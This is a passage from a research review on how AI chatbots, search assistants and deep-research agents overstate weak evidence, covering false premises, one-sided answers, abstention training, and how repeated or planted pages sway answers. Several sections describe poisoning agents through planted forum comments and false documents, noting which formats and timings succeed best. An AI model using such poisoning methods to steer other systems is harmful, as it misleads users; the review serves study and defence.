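Sometimes the overstatement is in the user's question. Someone who asks why the Norvane 200 leaks is assuming that it does, and an assistant that searches for causes may find some without checking that assumption.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots handle false premises about recent events. One question drew on a BBC article which reported that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative policy plan. The article credited the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform, but the question asked for the percentage "according to the Heritage Foundation". One option was 53%, so a chatbot that matched the number to the topic without checking its source would give the wrong organisation's estimate. The last option was that there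 was not enough information to answer.

| Model | Accepted the false premise | Chose the right option |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 22% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 41% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 19% |

The same four models answered between 88% and 96% of ordinary questions correctly. The table is based on 100 English questions per model from February 2026. "Accepted" also covers answers in which the model neither mentioned nor corrected the error. Grok 4 flagged 59% of the false premises but got 70% of the questions right, so in at least 11 cases it answered correctly without warning the user about the premise. Claude often recognised that something was wrong but then chose a wrong option. Its response would still alert the user, which Suzgun and colleagues consider valuable in itself.

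In the main part of the study, which used well-formed questions, dropped qualifiers such as "proposed" accounted for only 1.5% of the 1,497 errors. That figure may understate how common they are in ordinary answers, because a multiple-choice test offers few opportunities to drop a qualifier. Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote the questions from BBC articles, also sometimes dropped qualifiers, for example by changing "more than 34%" to "34%".

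### One-sided answers to disputed questions

An answer can also sound settled because it omits the other side. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues measured this in public search assistants and deep research agents in August 2025. They used 168 debate questions from ProCon, a site that sets out both sides of contested issues, and 135 questions from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology, for a total of 303.

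Software split each answer into statements and recorded which sources each one cited. An LLM judge then decided which of the listed sources supported each statement. For debate questions, it also rated how confident each answer sounded on a scale of 1 to 5 and labeled each statement as agreeing with the question's slant, disagreeing with it or neutral. The audit combined these results into eight measures.

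| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| One-sided answer | Lacks a statement on at least one side (debate questions only) |
| Overconfident answer | One-sided, and scores 5 for confidence |
| Relevant statements | Statements that help answer the question ÷ all statements |
| Uncited sources | Listed sources that the answer never cites ÷ listed sources |
| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports ÷ relevant statements |
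| Source necessity | Fewest sources needed to cover all the supported statements ÷ listed sources |
| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the statement ÷ citations |
| Citation thoroughness | Accurate citations ÷ all the accurate citations that were possible |

By this definition, the overconfidence rate can never exceed the one-sidedness rate, and even an extremely confident answer is not counted as overconfident if it contains one opposing remark. Citation accuracy is close to the citation precision discussed in earlier sections. An answer about the Norvane that cited every blog post repeating the owner's story would score well on citation thoroughness, since each post supports the sentence, but the extra posts would count as redundant under source necessity.

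The results are percentages. Lower is better for one-sided, overconfident, uncited and unsupported, and higher is better for the rest.

| System | One-sided | Over-confident | Relevant | Uncited | Unsup-ported | Necessity | Accuracy | Thorough-ness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Search* | | | | | | | | |
| You.com | 51.6 | 19.4 | 75.5 | 1.1 | 30.8 | 69.0 | 68.3 | 24.4 |
| Bing Copilot | 48.7 | 29.5 | 79.3 | 36.2 | 23.1 | 50.4 | 65.8 | 20.5 |
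| Perplexity | 83.4 | 81.6 | 82.0 | 8.4 | 31.6 | 68.9 | 49.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 90.4 | 70.7 | 85.4 | 0.0 | 47.0 | 67.3 | 39.8 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 16.4 | 41.1 | 51.7 | 58.9 | 32.8 | 31.4 | 17.9 |
| *Deep research* | | | | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 15.2 | 87.5 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 87.5 |
| You.com | 63.1 | 19.6 | 45.5 | 66.3 | 74.6 | 63.2 | 72.3 | 83.5 |
| You.com ARI | 0.0 | – | 37.2 | 0.0 | 62.9 | 42.7 | 39.3 | 96.8 |
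| Perplexity | 63.1 | 5.6 | 22.5 | 57.5 | 97.5 | 5.5 | 58.0 | 9.1 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8 | 0.0 | 13.2 | 32.6 | 90.2 | 31.2 | 62.1 | 13.2 |
| Gemini | 80.1 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 14.5 | 53.6 | 33.1 | 50.3 | 27.1 |

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues conclude that deep research modes are less overconfident than ordinary search but still one-sided. All but one of the deep research agents were clearly one-sided, but whether overconfidence fell depended on the product. It fell from 81.6% to 5.6% at Perplexity and from 29.5% to zero at Microsoft, and didn't change at You.com. At OpenAI, GPT-5 scored about the same in both modes, so the large drop from GPT-4.5 probably comes more from the new model than from deep research.

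Answers with a more cautious tone were not necessarily more balanced or better supported. None of the answers from Copilot's deep research mode were overconfident, but 94.8% of them gave only one side, about twice the rate for Bing's ordinary search.

Part of the one-sidedness comes from the questions. One example, "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", asks for reasons on one side. An assistant that supplies them is arguably doing what the user asked. When the researchers asked GPT-5's deep research mode why we should ban bottled water, and then why we should not, it argued mostly for whichever side the question favoured. A user who asks only one of these questions won't learn from the answer that the other side has a serious case. But the test is lenient, because a single opposing statement is enough to pass and GPT-5's reports averaged 142 statements.

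The confidence ratings are less certain than the one-sidedness rates. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.72 with those of two human annotators on 100 answers, but its instructions describe the top score, 5, as language that is "very clear and confident", so an answer could score 5 for being clearly written.

Some of the source and citation figures look doubtful. Four of the eight results for GPT-5's deep research mode are either 87.5% or its complement, 12.5%, which would be a strange coincidence for separately calculated measures. For Perplexity's deep research mode, the sources supported only 2.5% of relevant statements, yet 58% of citations were accurate. Both figures could be right only if most of the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The correlation between the judge's decisions about support and human decisions was also only 0.62.

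### Getting a system to decline

A system could avoid overstating weak evidence by not answering. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a detector for cases where the retrieved text is not enough to answer the question. They call a context sufficient if it makes some plausible answer possible, even an incorrect one, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Given the definition and one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro classified 93% of 115 test cases correctly.

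Declining whenever the context is insufficient would lose many correct answers, because the leading models still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of such cases. They may have filled a gap from parametric knowledge or guessed well. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the detector with the model's own confidence to decide when to answer. The share of the system's answers that were correct rose by 2% to 10%. Fine-tuning (further training) was less successful. It made one model, Mistral 3, decline more often, but the model also gave fewer correct answers.

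The detector does not address the problem of relying on a single source. If the assistant retrieves only the owner's comment, "yes, it leaks" is a plausible answer, and the detector may classify the context as sufficient. If the assistant also retrieves the laboratory test, the detector may classify the evidence as inconclusive and the system may decline to answer, even though it now has more to tell the user.

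Shin and colleagues train the model itself to decline. They sort questions by whether the model can answer without any passages and whether the passages contain the answer. The training favours a correct answer if at least one of these is true. Otherwise it favours "I don't know", even over a correct answer, because a correct answer could only be a lucky guess.

Their method, ERA, gives extra weight to training examples where the model's estimates disagree. One estimate uses the question alone and the other also uses the passages. Each divides a total of 1 between "supported" (*S*), "unsupported" (*U*) and "uncertain". The conflict between them is

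κ = *S*(question) × *U*(with passages) + *U*(question) × *S*(with passages)

If the first estimate is 0.7 supported and 0.2 unsupported, and the second is 0.1 supported and 0.8 unsupported, the conflict score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. The score is lower when either estimate is more uncertain. ERA also reduces the extra weight when the estimate made with the passages is uncertain, so the model doesn't learn too much from unclear text.

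Each method's score combined the quality of its answers with the quality of its refusals, on a scale from 0 to 1. ERA scored 0.545 with Qwen3-8B and 0.604 with Llama 3.1-8B, compared with 0.465 and 0.524 for the best earlier training method. But the Llama version gave a wrong answer in about a third of its attempts, and about half of its refusals were to questions it should have been able to answer.

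Simply requiring high confidence left far more answerable questions unanswered. In one setting, Qwen answered only when it assigned at least a 90% probability to its answer being true. Every answer it gave was correct, but it answered just 1.4% of the questions it could have answered.

ERA teaches a model to either answer or say "I don't know". For the Norvane, telling the user that one owner reported a single leak would be better than either. The training examples include no intermediate answers like this, so the method may reduce unsupported answers without making the remaining ones less overstated.

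### The objection to hedging

An assistant's answer can be close to useless if it qualifies every sentence. When "may" appears in all of them, readers can no longer tell which claims are doubtful. Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of this objection to constant hedging. They note that broad statements can simplify complex findings effectively, and that the public wants to know what results mean for people in general, not just for those in a study.

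Labelling evidence as uncertain can also make a model reject good evidence. In Bronder's colour experiment, when the record was marked "unchecked" and given other extra information, correct answers from true records fell from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12, while the model adopted false colours no less often. The label's own effect is unclear because the other information was added with it.

The objection is much weaker against specific wording. "As of 2019, New Jersey had nine casinos" is no longer than "There are currently nine casinos in New Jersey" and is more informative. "One owner reported a leak" is shorter than "Many users report that the Norvane 200 leaks". In most of the ForceBench examples, the accurate claim needs only a date, a range or the name of the group studied. Wang and colleagues did not test whether readers find the accurate versions as useful. This would be worth testing because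 a company that trains its assistant on user ratings will get whatever style users rate highly.

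## How one claim comes to fill the retrieved pages

An answer can leave out one side of a question because the model never received it. In the dishwasher example, four of the six passages the model received repeated one owner's story about a leak. This can happen without anyone intending it, because of how software ranks and splits pages or because websites copy one another. On an obscure question, only one relevant page may exist.

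### Ranking by resemblance

A text can match a question closely without answering it. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) measured this with pairs of documents and 250 questions per experiment. The dense retrievers gave higher scores to documents that were short, named the subject early and often, or spelled the name exactly as the question did.

One question was who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. Of the two documents compared, the first repeated the game's name and mentioned its mixed reviews. The second named the publisher, Ubisoft, but in the middle of text about a Nigerian town. The retrievers favoured the first. In tests that combined several such features, even the best retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time.

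Fayyaz and colleagues designed these pairs to be hard and tested research models rather than a commercial search engine. In pairs without the distractions, the better retrievers scored a passage containing the answer above a similar passage that lacked it.

The results still suggest how a good source can lose its place. A blog post headed "Does the Norvane 200 leak?" has the machine's name and the word "leak" in its first line, while the laboratory may give its result in a table halfway down a long report. Suppose the system gives the model only four passages, and the retriever produces these invented scores:

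| Passage | Score | Reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| First blog post | 0.86 | Yes |
| Second blog post | 0.84 | Yes |
| Third blog post | 0.83 | Yes |
| Owner's comment | 0.79 | Yes |
| Laboratory test | 0.71 | No |
| Manual | 0.55 | No |

The model now receives four accounts of the leak and none of the test. A filter for exact duplicates won't remove the repeats if the bloggers retold the story in their own words.

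One long document can also fill the retrieved results with a single claim, even if no other page copies it. OmniThink, an open-source research agent, cuts pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and uses the three closest matches for each section of its report, so all three could come from the same forum thread.

### The "Perspective" update

In 2025 Lily Ray, a specialist in search engine optimisation (SEO, the work of getting web pages to rank higher), asked Perplexity for the latest news in her field. According to *The AI Slop Loop* (Ray, 2026), the answer described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update". Core updates are broad changes to how Google ranks pages, and this one supposedly rewarded "deeper expertise" and "completion of the user journey".

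Ray doubted it at once because Google had not given core updates special names for years, it already had a search feature called Perspectives, and nobody had messaged her about an update while she was travelling. Perplexity cited two pages from SEO agency blogs, and she judged both pages to be machine-written inventions. She reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode later confidently described the same update.

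Other pages give an idea of what a retriever would find:

- *Google's September 2025 Algorithm Update Destroyed Traditional SEO Overnight* (2025) has marketing teams waking up on 13 September to find their strategies obsolete, and describes "three core pillars".
- Bizstim lists "User Journey Completion" and "Fresh Perspective Value" among the changes, and reports volatility of more than 40% during the rollout.
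- Publisher Collective's *Google’s September 2025 Update* calls the update a big shift in how Google evaluates content quality.
- LeadAdvisors' *Google September Core Update* still presented "Perspective" as the update's code name in a version dated 19 March 2026.

The shared vocabulary suggests that these pages drew on one another or on a common source, though it doesn't show which came first. Ray's theory is that a detail is invented in one machine-written article, automated sites rewrite the article, and the rewritten versions then serve as citations. That is plausible, but she did not trace the chain page by page. Nothing establishes that a machine wrote all four pages, either, and Publisher Collective's page carries a biography of one of its marketing staff.

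The claim that the update never happened comes from one practitioner, Ray, and much of the apparent confirmation leads back to her. She also published the text in her newsletter, and PPC Land, a trade publication, retold it and credited her. Someone counting pages would find three sources, but all three are based on Ray's account.

Some evidence comes from other sources. Google (2025) listed a "June 2025 core update" on its Search Status Dashboard, which fits Ray's point about names. Search Engine Roundtable (2025) reported that Google finished rolling out a different change, the August 2025 spam update, on 22 September, and SEOFOMO's *The latest in SEO & AI Updates & Releases* (2025) gave the same date. None of this proves there was no core update in September. Ray is probably right, but the case rests largely on her knowledge of the field.

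Real events may have made the story more convincing. The spam update was under way for most of September. Google had also blocked a URL setting called the num parameter, which affected the reports it gives site owners. LeadAdvisors lists the loss of that setting among the changes in the "Perspective" update. A reader who checked only that detail would find it was true.

The correction has become garbled too. Something Inc. says Ray invented the September update and spread it through machine-written posts as an experiment. Ray says she found it in an answer from Perplexity. She later published a different invented update as a test, in January 2026.

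### When only one page has an answer

Ray's test article described a core update that had not happened and included an absurd detail about leftover pizza. Ray reports that within 24 hours, AI Overviews presented the update as real and repeated the detail, although her site was the only one making the claim. The overview also connected the pizza detail to Google's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024. ChatGPT repeated the story too, but with a warning that it did not match Google's official announcements. Ray deleted the article after other sites began to repeat the story.

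Ray wondered whether her site's good standing had helped. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter who had learned of the problem from her, tried the same thing on a personal site with little traffic. He published a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he recalls that Google and ChatGPT were repeating it within 24 hours. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, according to a passage from the BBC article that Ray quotes.

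Germain also invented traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. When the host searched for them during the interview, the AI Overview named two and described their routines.

These few deliberate tests, by two people who had compared notes, can't show how often such errors occur. The tests also used topics that almost nobody searches for. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's search data for the hot dog topic is a flat line, which makes it easy for one page to dominate. On a popular subject, a new page would have to compete with many others.

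A reporter at Business Insider then tried to take Germain's title with an article of her own, and failed. Germain guesses that this was because several pages now carried his claim, including some blog posts and his BBC article, which repeated it to say that it was false. A retriever that matches words could well return a debunking alongside the claim it debunks. The debunking can help only if the passage that reaches the model includes the denial.

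### One forum page, many questions

Answers about popular subjects can also depend on a few pages. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied how often research agents use text that the public posts on sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. They gave five agents 176 questions in 11 groups, on subjects such as cancelling a broadband contract, choosing antivirus software or finding a place for brunch. Most questions within a group were rewordings of one another.

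| Agent | User-generated share of citations | User-generated pages cited for two or more questions in a group |
|---|---|---|
| OmniThink | 18.9% | 18 |
| STORM | 18.6% | 160 |
| Co-STORM | 16.9% | 47 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 12.1% | 102 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.4% | Not reported |

OpenAI's agent cited only three such pages in 176 reports, so deep research does not have to rely heavily on forums. But the researchers could see only what the two commercial products cited, not everything the products retrieved.

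The last column matters more for fabricated consensus. An agent may run dozens of searches for one report, but searches for related questions often returned the same pages. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products. Gemini's agent cited another video, about cancelling a broadband contract, 19 times. Rewording a question may therefore not get a user a second opinion. Switching agents may not either, since STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 of these recurring pages.

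To measure the effect of a single comment, Zhang and colleagues added a short recommendation of an invented product or business to one user-generated page for each group. They altered only the copy that reached the agent and left the live web alone. The chance that a report mentions the invention is then

P(mention) = P(page returned) × P(mention, given that the page was returned)

| Agent | Page returned | Mention, if returned | Mention, all runs |
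|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

Across these groups, one comment on one page appeared in between a fifth and over a third of the reports. The paper's abstract gives 38–51%, but that range comes from the middle column, which counts only runs where the page came up.

Results differed by subject. When the page was retrieved, an invented roadside assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in no more than 30%. The researchers suspect that models are more likely to reject unknown cryptocurrencies. They could test very little for weight-loss supplements because hardly any user-generated pages recurred.

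The researchers chose subjects where people value advice from other users, and pages that already came up often. A comment on an ordinary thread would reach far fewer reports. The three agents tested ran on GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, and a newer model might be harder to fool. In a later test on 460 more varied questions about supplements, Co-STORM recommended an invented compound in 10% of its reports.

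### False documents in deep research

The invented businesses only had to appear in a list of recommendations. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) set a harder test, in which success meant getting an agent to adopt a false conclusion as its own.

The researchers took 100 research tasks and wrote a false conclusion for each, which they checked by hand against authoritative sources. A model then wrote documents supporting each conclusion. The researchers kept a document only if five models with web search all judged it misleading, which left 5,933. They placed some of these among the material that two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, could retrieve. Each agent ran with three different models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. An agent's report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it merely mentioned or rejected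 it.

| False documents available | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 54.7% |
| 2 | 59.5% |
| 3 | 61.0% |
| 4 | 60.3% |
| 5 | 58.3% |

The three models that ran the agents were among the five that had judged every document misleading, so they could recognise the falsehood when asked to check a document. But they often accepted it during a long research task.

Going from one document to five made little difference. One page was usually enough, as it was in Ray's own pizza test, which complicates her view that AI search treats a claim as fact once enough pages repeat it. Copies may matter more because they raise the chance that at least one is retrieved. If each copy had an independent 20% chance, at least one of five would be retrieved for 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of answers. The gain would be smaller in practice because copies match the same searches and tend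 to be retrieved together. When Zhang and colleagues altered three pages instead of one, the share of runs that included at least one altered page rose from 57–76% to 66–88%.

Gemini Deep Research behaved differently, adopting the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. The researchers supplied the documents through Gemini's option for a user's own files, so the two set-ups are not quite the same.

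The look of a source affected the results more than the number of copies. In the open-source agents, documents written like academic papers succeeded in 61.0% of reports, blog posts in 53.0%, news articles in 44.0% and social media posts in 37.5%. When the format stayed a paper but the institution changed from prestigious to obscure, the rate fell from 61.0% to 46.2% in the open-source agents and from 54% to 8% in Gemini. Zhang was therefore overstating it when he said, in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, that models treat a random Reddit comment and a government page almost the same. A claim can also become more persuasive when somebody turns a forum comment into an article, even if the article adds no evidence.

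A document's position in the search results hardly mattered, but its timing did. False documents succeeded in 40.5% of reports when they arrived before the research, 44.2% when they arrived during it, and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. When a false document arrives earlier, later searches can still turn up something better.

Zhu and colleagues also tested two defences with DeerFlow. Without them, 60–76% of its reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. An instruction to verify evidence lowered this to 37–57%, and a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim lowered it to 20–58%. With both defences, the rate was 15–62%, so for one model the combination did worse than either defence alone. The checking agent searched the same collection as the first agent, so it could find the false documents again and take them as confirmation.

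This experiment measures what happens once agents can retrieve a convincing false document, not how often they encounter one. Some of the false conclusions also concerned studies or events that do not exist, and few accurate pages contradict claims about an invented study.

### Google's summaries and its first page

In the Washington University audit, by contrast, Xu and colleagues classified 14.2% of the links in AI Overviews as user-generated content, compared with 49.9% of the links on the first page of ordinary results for the same searches. In health, the shares were 10.7% and 26.7%. Reddit accounted for less than 1% of the overviews' citations. The smaller share of user-generated content partly explains why the overviews' sources scored higher for credibility than the first page as a whole.

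The overviews' citations were also less concentrated than the links on the first page of results. The five most cited sites made up 20% of citations, while the five most common sites on the first page made up 47% of links. Nearly 30% of the sites cited in an average overview did not appear on the first page, and few of these additional links were to user-generated content. Google evidently selects sources for its overviews differently, and for most searches the selection looks like an improvement.

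The audit gives less reassurance about the cases above. It used trending searches, which tend to be about events that many outlets cover, so it could not show what happens when only one page has an answer. The user-generated share was also much higher for shopping (25.9%), cars (27.4%) and beauty (28.9%), which are closer to the subjects that Zhang and colleagues chose. The user-generated category covers only a list of social platforms, so the agency blogs that described the "Perspective" update would not count, and an overview that relied on them entirely would score zero.

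### What companies have replied

Google told the BBC that "data voids", subjects with little reliable material, can lower the quality of results. Ray reports that Google also said it was "working to stop AI Overviews showing up in these cases". She objects that AI Overviews had already been running for two years. According to Germain, Google and OpenAI both said they knew about the problem and were working on it. After Ray posted about the "Perspective" answer, Perplexity's chief executive pointed it out to his head of search.

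Reddit told 404 Media that it has 20 years of experience removing manipulated content, and that it will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove a human is behind them. Volunteers do much of this work. The moderators of one forum, r/biohackers, banned discussion of peptides because companies selling them had posted so much disguised promotion.

An agent could also ignore user-generated sites. When Zhang and colleagues blocked them in Co-STORM, the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They still describe blocking as harmful to quality, arguing that an automatic score may not reflect the loss of first-hand experience. That is a fair point for a question such as whether a dishwasher leaks, since owners are among the few people who would know. Blocking would not have stopped the "Perspective" story, which spread through company websites.

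Google's plan to withhold overviews when there is a data void would deal with the hot dog ranking with little loss to users, because hardly anyone asks about it. The September update is harder to catch this way because many pages describe it in detail, and a system that counts pages would classify it as well covered. The system would have to detect that the pages had no evidence of their own.

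## How models weigh documents that repeat one another

Suppose the retriever has given the model the owner's comment and the three blog posts that retell it. The answer about the Norvane 200 depends on whether the model treats them as four reports of a leak or as four versions of one report. In several experiments from 2026, repeating a text made models much more likely to accept its claims. In other experiments, repetition had little effect, or a model gave copies less weight when it had information about where they came from.

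Near-copies are common in news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the genuine copies they labelled were news agency stories or articles shared between papers with the same owner. The search compared wording and missed all 200 articles that the researchers had a language model rewrite.

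### Paraphrases and distinct documents

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) compared the two kinds of repetition on GroupQA, a collection of 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions with 15,058 documents. GPT-4o wrote the questions, such as "Does caffeine improve long-term memory?" Naphade searched Google for each answer phrased as a statement, kept the most relevant paragraph from each page, and had two language models sort the pages into "yes" and "no". The models being tested received only the text, without web addresses or dates.

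Each model first answered without any documents. Naphade then supplied up to ten documents that all opposed the model's answer and recorded whether the answer reversed. The documents were distinct pages in one condition and paraphrases of a single page in the other.

| Model | Reversed by distinct documents | Reversed by paraphrases | Mean number needed, distinct | Mean number needed, paraphrases |
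|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

"Gemini-2.5-FL" is the paper's own abbreviation, presumably for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

In all four models, paraphrases reversed more answers than distinct documents did, but the mean number needed to reverse an answer was also higher. Both results can hold because the mean covers only the answers that reversed. In an invented example with ten questions, distinct documents reverse six answers, each after the first document, so the mean is 1. Paraphrases reverse the same six after the first document and two more after the fifth. The share of reversed answers rises from 60% to 80%, and the mean rises to (6 × 1 + 2 × 5) ÷ 8 = 2.

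Naphade's curves for Llama-3.1-70B roughly follow this pattern. Distinct documents reversed more answers than paraphrases when the input contained one or two documents, but paraphrases reversed more as the number grew. Oddly, the two conditions differ even at one document, where neither involves repetition. Rewording may have weakened the text, since another study, described below, found that models answer less accurately from one paraphrase than from the original.

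The two conditions may not have had equal numbers of documents, which could account for part of the result. GroupQA has on average fewer than five documents for each side of a question, whereas a model can write as many paraphrases as the experiment needs, and the paper doesn't state whether the numbers were matched. If there were more paraphrases than distinct documents, the paraphrases had more chances to reverse an answer. Naphade's judges also rated three quarters of the documents as weak, so an extra distinct page may often have added little. Even with both objections, models kept changing their answers in response to text that contained nothing new.

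These rates come from one-sided sets of documents. When models received all the documents for a question, from both sides, only 10% to 22% of answers changed, and 68% to 73% agreed with the side that had more documents. Repetition also had less influence when the input already contained one document for each side. In that situation, distinct documents influenced Llama-3.1-70B more than paraphrases did, though this was not always true of the smaller models. Naphade therefore recommends seeking out pages that disagree, which for the Norvane would mean finding the laboratory test.

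When the input held one document for each side, models were slightly more likely to keep their original answer if the document agreeing with it came first. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 3.5%, which is small compared with the effect of repetition.

The model also usually failed to identify which document had most influenced its answer. On 200 questions, Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the right one 26% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing among nine documents. Some of the errors may come from the removal test. Yuan and colleagues found that such a test can miss a document's influence when the same fact appears elsewhere in the input.

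The paper's claim that larger models are less influenced by documents is less well supported. The paper reports that documents shifted Llama-3.1-70B's probability of answering "yes" by only 0.0074 on average, but the curve it fits to ten models implies a shift of about 0.12 for a model of that size.

### Repetition against a more credible source

GroupQA removed all information about who had written each page. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) included this information in *Whose Facts Win?* to study how models weigh repetition against credibility. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on 7,440 conflicts about invented people, places, products and other subjects.

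In a typical test, the model receives two tables about a woman called Sarah Kim that are identical except for her date of birth. One comes from the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights and the other from a social media user. The model has to choose one date. The woman and the registry are both invented, so the model can't have learned the answer in training.

A model may favour an answer for reasons unrelated to the source, such as a habit of choosing the first option. The researchers therefore ran every conflict in both orders and measured how much naming the sources changed the answer:

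source preference = P(answer A | sources named) − P(answer A | no sources named)

If the model gives the registry's date a probability of 0.50 when neither table has a source and 0.70 when both do, its preference for the registry over the user is 20 percentage points. The reported figures are averages over all the conflicts.

All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one without. Overall, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, ahead of named individuals and social media users. Eleven of the models ranked both agencies and newspapers above both named individuals and social media users. Models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

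The researchers then tried three ways of giving the social media side an advantage in numbers, to separate the effect of more sources from that of more text.

| Evidence against the government's answer | Sources | Copies of the table | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, with a table each | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| Two users, named above a single table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 |

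In the first and third settings, all 13 models came to favour the social media answer, but in the second they still preferred the government's. The models were therefore responding mainly to the repeated text, since printing one user's table twice had nearly as much effect as adding a second user with a table, while adding a second user's name without repeating the table had little effect.

This suggests two errors. The models gave a lot of extra weight to a second copy of the same user's table, which should have added nothing. They also gave little weight to a second person who agreed unless the table appeared again, even though that person might be an independent source. The layout of the evidence can evidently matter as much as its origin. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) tests this effect by splitting and merging records with the same content.

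Repetition also made models favour a table with no source over one with a named source. The effect was strongest when neither table had a source, so models still gave some weight to credibility.

Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess each source's credibility, adding that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This moved the models back toward their original ranking but in most cases did not fully restore it.

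### Training a model to ignore repeats

Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues took Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models in the study, and trained a copy of it (the student) to give the same answers as the original (the teacher), even when one table appeared twice. The training minimised

0.2 × D(teacher, no repeat ‖ student, no repeat) + 0.8 × D(teacher, no repeat ‖ student, repeat)

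D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and equals zero when they match. The first term keeps the student close to the teacher's usual probabilities. The second term has four times the weight and penalises the student for changing its answer because of a repeat. The teacher never receives the repeated version, so repetition cannot affect the answer it supplies.

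The model was trained on newspapers and named individuals, then tested on governments and social media users. The trained model was also told to consider the credibility of its sources.

| Conflict | Shift caused by repetition, before | After | Preference for the government, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 | 9.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

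The first row gives the paper's headline figure, a 79.2% reduction. It comes from one small model on one pair of source types, and both the prompt and the training contributed to it.

Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would also have worked in such a simple test. On the open web, exact duplicates are only part of the problem, and deleting similar texts could discard an independent report. Their method might have the same fault, because it trains the model to ignore repeated content but not to recognise when matching reports come from separate observations.

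The main experiments also forced the models to choose an answer when the evidence gave them no good way to decide. To check the source rankings, the researchers added a "Can't be answered" option. Most models assigned it a low probability, and 11 of the 13 produced the same ranking as before. The researchers didn't rerun the repetition tests with this option.

### Copies of a news report

Metales and colleagues tested repetition with an option to avoid choosing "True" or "False". They asked four models to judge claims about invented people, using short news reports from invented outlets. The table shows the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted as true when it had to answer "True" or "False". Without a report, no model accepted more than 1% of them.

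| Reports in the input | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical, from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical, from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Ten identical, from ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three with different wording, from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
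| Three identical, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

The two smaller models were far more likely to accept a false claim when they saw three copies of a report than when they saw one. The outlets' names contributed a good deal to this effect. Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet, so it was not responding to repeated text alone, whereas the models that Schuster and colleagues tested mostly were.

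Both smaller models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Part of phi4's drop may come from answers that ran past the length limit, because the researchers counted those as not accepting the claim.

Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything based on one report, so copies could hardly increase its acceptance. This may also explain why five false documents did hardly more damage than one in Zhu and colleagues' deep research tests.

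Of the four models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently used information about the documents' origins. Its acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76% with three copies, but the increase was not statistically significant. With three differently worded reports, it accepted every claim. It accepted none when a note identified the three copies as reprints of one wire story, and almost none when a table showed their shared source without instructions on how to interpret it.

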